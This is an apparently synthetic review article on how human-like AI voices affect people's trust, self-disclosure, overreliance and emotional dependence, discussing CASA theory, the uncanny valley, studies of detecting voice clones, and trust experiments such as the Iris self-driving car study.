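# Human-like AI voices and their effects on trust, self-disclosure and overreliance

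## What a human-like voice is and how its effects are measured

A human-like AI voice is synthetic speech that listeners find close to a human speaker's. Phone assistants, companion apps, customer-service lines and some robots now use such voices. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study whether these voices make people trust a system more, follow its advice when the advice is wrong, tell it more about themselves, or come to depend on it.

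Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her prescribed blood thinner. The assistant answers in a warm, unhurried voice that one dose will do no harm. This is bad advice, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. She may think the assistant is more reliable than it is, and she may take the tablet. While explaining why she needs it, she may mention a drinking problem she has told nobody about, which a company then has in its logs. If she found the conversation comforting, she may come back every night until she feels uneasy without it. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a person can take the tablet while doubting the assistant, or confide in it and ignore its advice.

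The assistant could have shown the same wrong sentence on a screen, so we need to find out what the voice adds. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that people who don't realise they are talking to a machine may share sensitive information, put unwarranted trust in advice or fall for fraud. The woman with the ibuprofen knows she is talking to a machine, but she may still respond to it socially. According to the "computers as social actors" (CASA) theory, people tend to apply human manners and expectations to machines that talk.

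Talking to an AI is now ordinary. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports that 63% of those users talk to the app, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. Both figures probably overstate how many people hear an AI voice at any length. OpenAI's includes dictation, where the answer can come back as text, and Google's may include people who spoke only one question in a month. But neither figure covers people who phone a business and reach an AI. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) offers developers a conversational voice for phone calls at five cents a minute, plus the cost of the model behind it. The review company Yelp already uses it to take reservations and food orders.

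### How machines speak

Early voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa used a chain of separate programs. A speech recogniser turned the user's audio into text, another program worked out a reply, and a synthesiser read it aloud. The first ChatGPT voice feature kept this arrangement but used a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to generate the reply.

A chain like this passes on only words. If the woman's voice shook when she asked about the ibuprofen, the language model received the same text as if she had been calm. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026), two OpenAI engineers, say that the sequence added delay and ignored cues such as tone and pacing. The synthesiser also had little beyond the text to indicate how the reply should sound.

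Newer models take in speech and produce speech directly. Because they train on audio, they keep details that transcription loses, and they can answer a frightened speaker differently from a bored one. The first models of this kind in ChatGPT, under the name Advanced Voice Mode, still took turns with the user. A small separate program detected silence and treated it as the end of the user's turn, so the model could interrupt someone who had paused to think.

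"Full-duplex" models remove that restriction by listening and speaking at the same time. The French laboratory Kyutai released one, Moshi, in 2024, and OpenAI brought the approach to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live. Many times a second, GPT-Live selects among speaking, listening, pausing, interrupting and calling on other software. It also produces "mhmm" or "yeah" while the user is still talking. OpenAI will remove the two older voice options, Standard and Advanced, from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December 2026, though video and screen sharing will keep using Advanced for now, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026).

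When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live's voice model passes it to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going until the result comes back. In an answer about a drug, the pharmacology and the soothing tone can therefore come from different models. A listener who takes the calm delivery as a sign that the answer is sound may be relying on a tone that has no connection to the answer.

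The change of architecture also makes research harder. An experimenter using a chain can send one sentence through two synthesisers and be sure that only the sound differs. A full-duplex model produces words, timing and sound together, so two versions will rarely give the same reply. Gausen and colleagues describe existing evaluations of voice systems as narrow and see clear gaps in knowledge about how users experience full-duplex speech. Experiments with recorded clips can't fill those gaps, because recordings can't respond to the listener, for example by murmuring agreement at the right moment.

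### What a designer can set

People can adjust their own voices only slightly to suit the company and the occasion. Builders of talking machines have far more freedom, and Schreibelmayr and Mara (2022), in *Robot Voices in Daily Life*, borrow the term "design material" for the synthetic voice. The builders' choices produce what can be called a voice persona, the consistent character that a system's speech suggests.

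Some of the choices concern the sound itself: pitch, accent, apparent age, apparent gender, and timbre, which is the quality that makes two voices on the same note sound different. Others concern delivery, which covers pace, loudness, intonation, pauses and emotional colour. Delivery also includes small noises such as whispers, breaths, clicks and sighs, which Burgess, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Voice AI and authenticity*, count as part of a human voice. A speech model doesn't need to breathe, so an audible breath before a sentence is there because the training recordings contained breaths, or because somebody thought it would sound better. Still other choices concern the manner of speaking, such as fillers ("um", "got it"), expressions of sympathy, and how readily the system calls itself "I".

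Developers can now control much of how an AI voice sounds with a short written instruction. Those who use GPT-Live describe the tone, pace and conversational style they want in the system prompt, the text a model receives before any user speaks. They also choose from voices in a range of accents, dialects and languages, and some can apply for a custom voice. A bank's helpline and a companion app could therefore sound very different even if they run on the same model.

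A study that swaps one commercial voice for another changes many of these features at once, including timbre, accent and pace. If listeners trust the second voice more, nobody can tell which change caused the difference.

### Three comparisons

The claim that "voice increases trust" can rest on quite different experiments, and writers on the subject often run them together.

In a comparison of voice with text, half the participants hear an answer and the other half read it. Any difference between the groups may have a social cause, such as the feeling that somebody is there. It may also come from practical differences between listening and reading. Listeners can't skim or glance back at the previous sentence, and they usually have no link to click.

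In comparisons of human-like and machine-like voices, every participant hears speech, and the realism of the voice varies. Schreibelmayr and Mara ran a laboratory experiment of this kind with 165 people, each of whom listened to one of five female-sounding voices. The voices ranged from plainly artificial to a real human's, but the experimenters introduced every one as a robot's. Participants rated how human the voice sounded, gave the robot a name, and described what they imagined it looked like. The more realistic the voice, the more likely they were to pick a name like "Julia" over one like "T380". They also found the most realistic voice the most pleasant and the least eerie, although some theorists had expected an almost-human machine to unsettle people. Participants only judged recordings and didn't have to act on anything the voice said, so the results are evidence about liking and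 acceptance, but not about whether people would do what the voice told them.

An expressive voice varies its intonation, pace and emotional tone to suit the conversation. To test the effect of expressiveness, researchers compare expressive and neutral delivery by the same speaker. For example, one voice might read the same answer about ibuprofen once in a caring tone and once in a flat tone.

A result for one of these comparisons doesn't settle another. If people trust speech more than text, a robotic voice might earn as much trust as a lifelike one. If people prefer lifelike voices to robotic ones, that doesn't show whether a lifelike voice does more harm when it also sounds warm. A designer who wanted to reduce misplaced trust might put the answer on a screen if the cause were speech itself, make the voice more mechanical if the cause were its realism, or keep the voice and tone down the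 warmth if the cause were warmth.

Whether a voice counts as "human-like" depends on when listeners judged it. Gausen and colleagues report that synthetic speech has improved so much that the traditional listening tests of quality are becoming uninformative. A voice rated human-like in a study ten years ago might well sound like a machine to listeners today.

### The outcomes and their measures

Researchers look for several different effects, and the everyday word "trust" covers at least two of them.

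| Outcome | What it is | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | What people report about how trustworthy, accurate or safe a system is | Rating scales |
| Reliance | Acting on a system's advice, whatever one says about trusting it | Advice accepted; changes from a first answer |
| Overreliance | Accepting the advice when it is wrong | Acceptance of deliberately wrong answers |
| Underreliance | Rejecting the advice when it is right | Rejection of correct answers |
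| Self-disclosure | Revealing personal information to a system | Coded transcripts |
| Emotional dependence | Feeling a need for the system, and distress when separated from it | Questionnaires, ideally repeated over weeks |

Stated trust is the easiest measure to collect. After using a system, participants rate how far they agree with statements such as "I can count on this assistant", often from 1 to 7. But these ratings may not predict what people do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as a state of mind and overreliance as a behaviour, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A woman might rate her trust in an assistant at three out of seven and still follow its advice to take ibuprofen because the pharmacy has closed.

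Some experimenters measure trust with money, using a trust game. In the usual version, the participant receives a small sum and decides how much of it to send to a partner, here a talking machine. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the partner can return a share or keep it all. Because participants risk losing the money they send, the amount is better evidence of trust than a rating on a scale. Researchers tend to call this amount "trust", which is reasonable if the word means expecting the partner to be generous. A participant could expect generosity from a machine without believing that it knows anything about drug interactions.

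The simplest measure of reliance on advice is how often people's final answers match the machine's. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is a flawed measure because it also counts everyone who would have given that answer unaided. In better designs, researchers record people's first answers before showing them the advice. They then measure how often people switch to the machine's answer or, if the answer is a number, how far they move towards it, which is called the "weight of advice".

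Following advice is a mistake only when the advice is bad, so a study of overreliance has to include some bad advice on purpose. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did this, though with a text chatbot rather than a voice. The study gave 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, with the chatbot's answer beside each one. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the questions with wrong answers were chosen at random. For example, when the question was which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror, the chatbot answered either bottlenose dolphins (right) or Asian elephants (wrong). The study also randomly assigned each person a warm or a neutral chatbot. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited.

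Participants agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its wording was warm. Yazan and colleagues did not record participants' own answers before they saw the chatbot's, so some of those who agreed must have been going to give the same wrong answer anyway. Random assignment should make this about equally common in both groups, so it should not explain the difference between them. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none, which depended more on their prior trust in chatbots than on the answers themselves. Pay was ten pence a question, so participants had little at stake. The experiment is good evidence that warm wording can raise overreliance, but it leaves open whether a warm voice would.

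These methods are harder to apply to spoken conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the standard measures assume a single moment when a person accepts or rejects a recommendation, whereas influence in a long exchange builds up over many turns. A spoken conversation often has no such moment to record and leaves no draft or clicked link to examine afterwards.

To measure self-disclosure, researchers have coders read the transcripts, preferably without knowing which version of the system each person used, and count the personal facts or grade how intimate they are. Asking people how much they would be willing to reveal is easier but gives weaker evidence, because it records what they say they would do rather than what they actually reveal. Transcripts also miss personal information conveyed by the sound of a speaker's voice. Schreibelmayr and Mara point out that listeners can infer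 a stranger's gender, age and mood from the voice alone.

Emotional dependence takes time to develop, so researchers can't observe it in an hour in a laboratory. They use questionnaires to ask people whether they would feel upset if they lost access to the system, or whether they turn to it before friends. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports a safety score called "emotional reliance", which is easy to confuse with emotional dependence. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.82 and its predecessor 0.88, a difference that was not statistically significant. These scores rate the models' replies to deliberately difficult prompts from real conversations. They don't measure how attached any user became, which OpenAI says it intends to track over the longer term now that the voice is in use.

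## Why people treat a talking machine as a social partner

People often treat computers politely even though they know that a computer has no feelings to hurt. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, based a theory on this behavior, and in 1994 he, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber named it "computers are social actors" (CASA). According to the theory, a few human-like cues, such as a voice, are enough to make people apply the manners and stereotypes they use with one another. Reeves and Nass (1996) made the broadest version of the claim, calling people's dealings with computers, television and new media "fundamentally social and natural".

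Nass and his colleagues usually took a known finding about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and checked whether the finding still held. Reeves and Nass give the example of an author who phones a reader to ask about his book. The reader will probably say it was fine, but might be harsher if somebody else phoned. The researchers tested whether people would likewise rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating.

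### The founding voice experiments

Nass, Youngme Moon and Carney ran this experiment with 30 people and a text-only computer, and again with 30 people and a computer that talked. In the voice version, each participant had a lesson from the computer, took a test, and then heard the computer assess their answers and praise its own teaching. They then answered 21 written questions about how well the computer had done. A third answered on the computer that had taught them, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper.

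People who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it higher than the other two groups did. Their ratings also varied less from person to person. The researchers took this smaller variation as a sign of politeness, since candid opinions tend to differ more. They had recruited experienced computer users so that no participant would think a computer deserved politeness. But each group had only ten people, so one or two generous raters could have raised a group's average considerably.

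In 1997 Nass, Moon and Nancy Green published an experiment on gender stereotypes. A computer taught forty people about "computers and technology" and "love and relationships" in a recorded male or female voice. Another computer, with a different male or female voice, then praised the tutor's work. Participants rated the female-voiced tutor as more informative about love and relationships than the male-voiced one, and less informative about technology. They also found praise more convincing in a male voice. Afterwards they all said the sex of a computer's voice made no difference to them and that it would be ludicrous to stereotype a machine.

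These voices came from recordings of real people, so participants may have been stereotyping the speakers they heard. Eun-Ju Lee, Nass and Scott Brave avoided this problem by using synthetic speech that nobody could mistake for a person's. Their computer presented a case for one option in each of several dilemmas, using a "male" voice pitched at 115 hertz or a "female" voice pitched at 220 hertz. Participants followed the "male" computer's suggestion more often, so even a crude voice could affect people's choices as well as their answers on a rating scale.

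Nass's group also found that people attach these responses to the voice rather than the machine. When one computer used two voices, participants gave a kinder assessment when the voice they had worked with asked for it than when the other voice did. In another experiment, participants rated a tutor higher when a different voice praised it than when its own voice did, much as people discount boasting. It made no difference whether the two voices came from one computer or two. So when GPT-Live's voice reads out a text model's answer, listeners will probably credit the voice.

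### Rules applied without thinking

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people apply social rules to computers "mindlessly", a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person responding mindlessly reacts to a few familiar cues and overlooks facts that call for a different reaction. Suppose a computer teaches someone, praises its own teaching and then asks for her opinion. She could work out that the computer won't mind a bad review, but nothing prompts her to, so she agrees, as she usually does with people.

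Nass proposed that the more human-like cues a machine gives, the stronger and broader people's social response to it will be. The cues he listed included language, a voice, a face, signs of emotion, attention to the user, unpredictability, and doing a job that people usually do, such as teaching. Current voice assistants have all of these except a face.

Speech may be an especially strong cue because, for nearly all of human history, only people could talk, so listeners had no reason to check whether speech came from a person. Nass and Brave make this evolutionary argument at length in *Wired for Speech* (2005). Heyselaar (2023) points out in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* that if people's social reactions evolved over many thousands of years, a few decades of living with computers shouldn't change them.

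Nass and Moon reject the simpler explanation that people sincerely believe the machine has a mind. The participants, who knew computers well, flatly denied treating the machines socially. These denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because people also deny stereotyping other people. Participants might also have a vague sense that somebody is there, which they would never defend to an experimenter.

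Two findings count against the idea that people are polite to a computer out of courtesy to its programmer. In the politeness experiments, the same programmers had written the software on both computers, yet participants were franker on the one across the room. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave everyone an identical session but told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmer. If people always had the programmer in mind, this instruction should have made no difference, but the two groups responded differently.

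A newer account gives more weight to experience. In *Building a stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue that people can develop habits specifically for machines, as well as borrowing those they use with humans. They say CASA needs this addition because people, technologies and the ways people use them have all changed. For example, someone who has owned a smart speaker for years might say "timer, ten minutes" to it more curtly than she would speak to a person. Such habits could weaken social responses to familiar machines, but they may not carry over from a smart speaker to a machine that laughs, hesitates and sounds very different.

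Schmitt (2025), in *How far should we trust the voice of AI?*, explains responses to lifelike voices by "stimulus generalisation", people's tendency to treat new things like similar things they already know. If people generalise in this way, their response should grow stronger as voices become more human-like. The evolutionary argument is that any speech at all signals a person, which implies that a robotic voice should draw nearly as strong a response as a lifelike one.

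People's beliefs about the speaker also affect how they respond. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) introduced the same interviewer to some participants as a human and to others as a computer. Participants made more effort to engage or appease the interviewer when they thought it was human. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of CASA, in which people respond to machines just as they do to each other. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which people give machines some, but not all, of the social treatment they give humans.

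### Speech as evidence of a mind

The CASA experiments tested how people behave towards something they know is a machine. In 2016 the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley tested whether hearing words instead of reading them makes people think that a human mind produced them. Some participants read a text, and others heard an actor speak the same words. Everyone then judged whether a person or a computer had written it. Listeners were more likely to say a person, whether the text was written by a person or generated by a computer.

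Participants who watched a silent, subtitled video of the performance were no more likely to infer a human author than those who only read the text. Speech also lost its advantage over text when the experimenters removed its natural variation in pace and intonation. When psychologists ask people what separates humans from everything else, most mention thinking and feeling, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. Listeners probably hear both in changes of pace and tone. A speaker slows down over a difficult point and speeds up when she is excited, and a transcript doesn't show those changes.

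Voice has similar effects between humans. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people judged a speaker more employable after hearing her than after reading a transcript, and were less inclined to dehumanise someone they disagreed with.

Schroeder and Epley used human actors, so their results don't prove that a synthetic voice would work as well. Still, the flat-voice result suggests two separate effects. People applied gender stereotypes to the computers in Lee, Nass and Brave's study even though the voices had very little natural expression. So a voice of almost any quality may bring out social habits, while the impression of a mind behind the words may depend on expressive delivery. If a speech model reads out advice about ibuprofen and slows down slightly before the dose, the listener may feel that somebody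 has thought about the dose.

### The theory after thirty years

Heyselaar repeated the text-only politeness experiment with 132 people, whose average age was about 23. The computer showed each person 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then set a 12-question test. It told everyone they had got eight right, whatever they had answered, and praised its own teaching as it went through the results. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

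In the original experiment, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In Heyselaar's experiment, it was 5.7 on both. She had enough participants to detect a difference half the size of the one Nass and his colleagues reported, so she is unlikely to have missed the effect by chance.

Heyselaar thinks the effect depended on novelty. In the early 1990s, people used computers mostly for email and word processing, and a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was a surprise. She notes that later experiments tended to find social responses when the technology was new, as with a talking car navigation system in 2005 or a lost robot asking for help in 2016. Experiments with a text chatbot in 2003 and with robots in 2021 found no social responses. But she classified these technologies as new or familiar after the results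 were known, and it isn't obvious that chatbots were already familiar in 2003 if robots were still new in 2016.

The average ratings don't fit well with the idea that people have stopped being polite. If they had, ratings on the same computer should have fallen, but those hardly changed, while ratings on the other computer rose. Heyselaar mentions that people may have been polite on both because they now assume all computers share data through the cloud. The original gap may also have been a product of very small groups. The two studies used different people and equipment, so comparing their averages can't show which explanation is right.

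*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* gives some support to the familiarity explanation. It reports no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but a clear one in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The older group grew up before computers behaved socially. But comparing age groups at a single point in time can't separate the effect of growing up in a particular decade from the effect of being older.

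Heyselaar followed the original script in leaving out nearly every human cue. Her computer made no sound, showed no faces and called itself "this computer" instead of "I". Her result is good evidence that young adults are no longer especially polite to such a machine, but it is much weaker evidence about a machine that talks, especially if Nass was right that human cues have a cumulative effect.

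Linguists at the University of California, Davis, came closer to testing this when they updated the 1997 gender experiment. They gave 85 students lessons from an app called "TutorBot", on the same two subjects as before, in synthetic voices from Amazon. The sex of the voice had no effect on what the students remembered or how they rated the app. But they rated Spanish-accented voices as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful than American-accented ones, even though they remembered just as much from both. The students did apply a human prejudice to a machine, but not the one Nass had found. Stereotypes about women and technology may have faded among American students since 1997, or the original result may have been a fluke.

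### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots seem almost human and liking gives way to unease. He thought liking recovers only when the likeness is complete. This dip is called the "uncanny valley". Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann (2025), in *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, apply the term to machines that sound almost human as well as to those that look it. A common explanation is a mismatch between what listeners expect and what they hear. A human timbre leads them to expect human rhythm, so a misplaced stress sounds wrong in a way it wouldn't from an obvious robot.

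An uncanny valley for voices would limit the effects in this report, because slightly imperfect voices would put people off. The evidence for one is thin. In Schreibelmayr and Mara's laboratory experiment, the most realistic voice was also the least eerie. Lavan and colleagues included a set of AI voices that listeners took for human only about 40% of the time, roughly where one would expect a valley, yet listeners rated these voices as slightly more trustworthy than real ones. That result is only indirect evidence, because trustworthiness isn't the opposite of eeriness.

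Lavan and colleagues note that people may become frustrated when a system sounds convincingly human but doesn't behave like a person. An assistant might sigh in sympathy about a user's divorce, then ask two minutes later how her husband is. Tests that use single recorded sentences can't detect this problem.

### Telling AI voices from human ones

Nass's participants easily recognised synthetic speech. Lavan and colleagues tested whether this is still true, using recordings of 40 real speakers and two kinds of AI voice from the company ElevenLabs. One was a "voice clone", a copy of a particular speaker made from about four minutes of recordings. The other was a generic voice generated to match a given sex, age and accent. Each voice spoke one sentence, and listeners said whether it was human or AI. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid,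 2025) describes a larger test with clones of 220 people.

| Test | Listeners | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues: generic AI and real voices | 50 | 41% | 81% |
| Lavan and colleagues: clones and real voices | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues: all three kinds together | 50 | Generic 39%, clones 70% | 72% |
| Barrington and colleagues: clones and real voices | 300 | 39% | 67% |

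In tests by Lavan and colleagues, listeners could barely tell voice clones from real people, if at all. Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' tests did better but still mistook about four in ten clones for real people. The materials may account for part of the difference. Lavan and colleagues used short sentences read aloud and edited breaths and hesitations out of both the human and artificial recordings, which removed some signs of a living speaker. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech and found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. They also played listeners examples of real and AI voices beforehand.

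Barrington and colleagues also played pairs of clips to a separate group of 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, people said it was the same person about 80% of the time. As with someone who answers a fraudulent phone call, nobody had told the listeners that some of the voices might be artificial.

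Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark any stretches that sounded artificial in recordings that were real, fully synthetic, or a splice of the two. Participants scored below chance on fully synthetic speech, but this result can't be compared with the percentages in the table because the score was the share of fifth-of-a-second windows classified correctly. A listener who flagged one strange word in a fully synthetic clip would score near zero despite having spotted the fake. Participants also rated qualities such as how mechanical and how expressive each voice sounded, and these ratings differed between real and synthetic speech. They apparently heard a difference but didn't use it to classify the speech correctly.

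All these listeners heard recordings, and most of them were listening for fakes. A live conversation gives people more speech to judge, which should help them, but someone booking a table has no particular reason to wonder whether the voice is real.

The crudeness of early speech synthesisers was an advantage for CASA research. Their odd pronunciation and rhythm kept reminding participants that they were listening to a machine, so any social response occurred despite that knowledge. If a caller mistakes a restaurant's AI for a waiter, however, that mistake is enough to explain her politeness. Experiments on lifelike voices therefore have to establish whether participants believe they are hearing a machine or a person. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether participants responded socially to something they knew was a machine or mistook it for a person.

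Listeners also mistake real people for machines. Lavan and colleagues used the same human recordings in their first two tests. Listeners judged 81% of them to be human when they were mixed with the weaker AI voices, but only 62% when they were mixed with the clones. As callers get used to good synthetic voices, some may start to mistake human receptionists for software and treat them accordingly.

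Most users of ChatGPT or a companion app know that they are talking to an AI, so CASA still applies to them. But the sound of the voice no longer reminds them. Gausen and colleagues point out that even crude synthetic voices produced social responses, and that listeners can no longer rely on a robotic tone to identify a machine. The woman asking about ibuprofen has to remember for herself that the calm voice belongs to a machine while she is worrying about her medicine.

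## How voice changes the trust people report

In experiments, people tend to rate an answer they hear as slightly more accurate than one they only read, perhaps because speech makes them feel that somebody has thought about it. But hearing answers doesn't reliably raise the trust they say they have in the system as a whole.

### Adding speech to a written answer

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) gave 2,165 American adults what looked like a chatbot. Participants clicked a button to ask 20 prepared questions about medicines, health, careers, travel and cooking, and received prepared answers. Half only read the answers on the screen, while the other half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. One question, similar to the one about ibuprofen, asked whether someone who already takes the painkiller Tylenol should also take a drug called Topamax.

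After each answer, participants rated its accuracy, rated how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end they rated how trustworthy the system was. They also placed it on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like, which added up to an anthropomorphism score out of 25.

The voice raised the anthropomorphism score slightly. The coefficient in the researchers' model was 0.36, but because of how they coded the two groups, the gap between them was probably twice that, or about 0.7 points out of 25. The voice also raised the odds of a higher rating for perceived accuracy by roughly a fifth, a small shift compared with how much participants differed from one another. For questions about medicines, the effect was about half its average size.

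The accuracy result is probably less certain than it looks. The paper reports a standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, of 0.004, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 in the matching analyses of risk and checking, which used the same participants. Such a low figure is implausible for a comparison between separate groups of this size. With a standard error like the other two, the effect on accuracy would still be statistically significant, but by a modest margin.

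The voice did not detectably change ratings of trustworthiness, risk or willingness to check. The risk result means little, because people rated how bad a mistake would be, which depends mostly on the subject. Someone could be sure that an answer about a drug was right and still rate a wrong one as extremely risky.

The result for trustworthiness is harder to explain. It may reflect how the study measured it, since participants rated trustworthiness once and accuracy 20 times. People who anthropomorphised the system more did rate it as more trustworthy. But one of the five anthropomorphism scales ran from "incompetent" to "competent", so the two scores partly measured the same thing.

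The most important result for safety is that Cohn and colleagues found no sign that extra confidence in an answer replaced checking it. Suppose a calm voice makes a woman a little more confident in a wrong answer about ibuprofen. If she still phones a pharmacist, the extra confidence does her no harm, because the pharmacist will catch the mistake. If confidence replaced such calls, even a small rise could lead more people to follow bad advice. Participants were also more willing to check answers about health and medicines than answers about travel or careers.

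This is only mildly reassuring. Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiment only said whether they would check, which takes no effort, whereas Yazan and colleagues logged the pages people visited. Cohn and colleagues' participants also all had the text in front of them, and someone who has only heard a drug's name may struggle to look it up. The estimate is also so imprecise that willingness to check could have fallen by about as much as perceived accuracy rose.

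Cohn and colleagues also varied how the system referred to itself, starting half the answers with what "I" had found and half with what "the system" had found. The wording had no effect on anthropomorphism. With "I", people rated answers about medicines as slightly more accurate and less risky, but answers about careers as slightly less accurate and riskier. The researchers suggest that "I" may make answers about medicines sound like an expert's and answers about careers sound like personal opinion, though they call the explanation for medicines speculative.

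The experiment shows that speech can raise belief in an answer, but it didn't vary whether the answers were right, so it doesn't show that speech raises belief in false ones.

Newer experiments have let people talk to a working system. In 2026 Tessitore and colleagues had participants complete story-based tasks with ChatGPT by voice or by text. Those who spoke reported more trust in technological systems in general, and the difference was moderately large. They did not find ChatGPT more truthful, more useful or easier to use, and they had just as many doubts about its accuracy. Earlier studies found almost the reverse, with voice improving people's opinion of the answers but not of the system. The questionnaire had nine items, so if the researchers tested each one separately, they had roughly a one in three chance of at least one positive result even if voice had no effect.

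*Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation* (Shi and Xue, 2026) reports a pilot study of tasks with strict rules, in which people who worked with an AI by voice produced worse results than people who typed. The gap between how much they trusted the AI and how much trust it deserved also tended to widen, although the pilot did not establish this firmly. Shi and Xue suggest that because talking is so easy, people put less thought into their requests but feel they have thought enough. If so, voice could cause misplaced trust without raising trust, because people would not notice that the work had got worse.

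Some of the effect may come from conversation rather than sound. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* reports two experiments in which people watched or listened to somebody else looking things up. Information seemed more credible when it came from a conversational agent than when it appeared as static text, and a feeling of social presence partly explained the difference. Participants seemed to enjoy the voice agent least, so enjoyment alone doesn't explain the higher credibility. In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, both groups saw a chat window with speech bubbles, so if that format already makes answers more credible, adding a voice would make less difference.

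### A car called Iris

*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) reports one of the best-known experiments on voice and trust, in which 100 people used a driving simulator. A third drove an ordinary car, and another third had a car that could steer and control its own speed. The rest had the same self-driving car, but the experimenters called it Iris, referred to it as female, and gave it a recorded human voice.

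On scales from 0 to 10, people rated Iris higher than the plain self-driving car for mental abilities such as sensing its surroundings and planning a route (7.3 versus 5.9). Iris also scored slightly higher on eight questions about trust, including how willing people were to give up control, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The difference was clearer in people's physical reactions. During a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car in a collision the experimenters had made unavoidable. The researchers measured the change in each person's heart rate, and 42 students watched videos and rated how startled each driver looked. People in Iris stayed calmer than people in the plain self-driving car. When Waytz and colleagues combined calmness with the questionnaire answers into one score for "overall trust", Iris scored higher.

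Calmness is a debatable sign of trust. A familiar voice could soothe a driver who had no particular opinion of the car's competence. And since the other vehicle was plainly at fault, staying calm is weak evidence of whether the driver would let Iris take over on a busy road.

The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the voice, because the car's name, gender and voice all changed together. People in the plain self-driving car also heard a human voice, because the experimenter read them nearly the same script. The difference in speech was therefore whether it seemed to come from the car or from the experimenter, though Cohn and colleagues cite the study as a comparison between a car with a voice and a car without one. The study supports the idea that a machine with a whole human identity can put people at ease, but it is weak evidence that a human-like voice raises stated trust.

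### Lifelike and robotic voices

Even if adding speech has only a small effect, making the speech more lifelike might have a larger one. People like lifelike voices better. In Schreibelmayr and Mara's study, listeners rated a real human voice 4.06 out of 5 for pleasantness on average, compared with 3.15 for an Amazon voice and 1.90 for the same Amazon voice at a cartoonish pitch.

Schreibelmayr and Mara also asked where people would accept a robot that spoke with the voice they had heard. Acceptance was highest for information and navigation (4.07 out of 5) and business and finance (3.46), and lowest for care (1.98) and companionship (1.68). The more human a voice sounded to people, the more they accepted it for each of these uses, and the link was strongest for care. People with a voice assistant at home gave much the same answers as people without one.

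None of these questions were about trust, and findings on trustworthiness conflict. Schreibelmayr and Mara cite a study in which listeners rated a real woman's voice as more trustworthy than two synthetic ones, but in a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners rated AI voices as slightly more trustworthy than real ones. The quality of the synthetic voices may explain the difference.

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) tested trust directly in *Talking body*. They recruited 800 people online and showed each a three-minute video in which a woman planned a holiday with a travel assistant called Otto. Otto was a smart speaker in half the videos and a humanoid robot in the other half. It spoke in one of four voices: the basic synthetic voice built into Apple's computers, a more advanced AI-generated voice, a real man's voice, or the man's voice edited to sound robotic.

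Participants answered two sets of questions about trust, one about Otto's competence, benevolence and integrity, as if it were a person, and one about its functionality, helpfulness and reliability as a piece of technology. The researchers wanted to know whether people would give a more human Otto more of the trust they give other people.

Ratings for the two kinds of trust were about the same for every combination of voice and body, mostly 5 or 6 on a seven-point scale. People rated the AI-generated and real voices as more human-like and likeable than the basic synthetic one, but they didn't trust them significantly more in either sense or see any difference in intelligence. The body mattered even less than the voice, though people found the plain speaker slightly more human-like than the robot.

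The researchers left the edited voice out of their main results because more than 30 people complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. Without it, the effect of voice on trust in Otto as a technology narrowly missed statistical significance, so a small effect remains possible.

The equal scores have at least two explanations. People may trust a talking machine in both ways at once. Or they may form one general impression of Otto and give similar answers to any favourable question about it, in which case the two questionnaires measure the same thing. The design also made it hard for voice to affect trust, because Otto booked the holiday successfully in every video, which gave viewers a better reason to trust it than its voice did.

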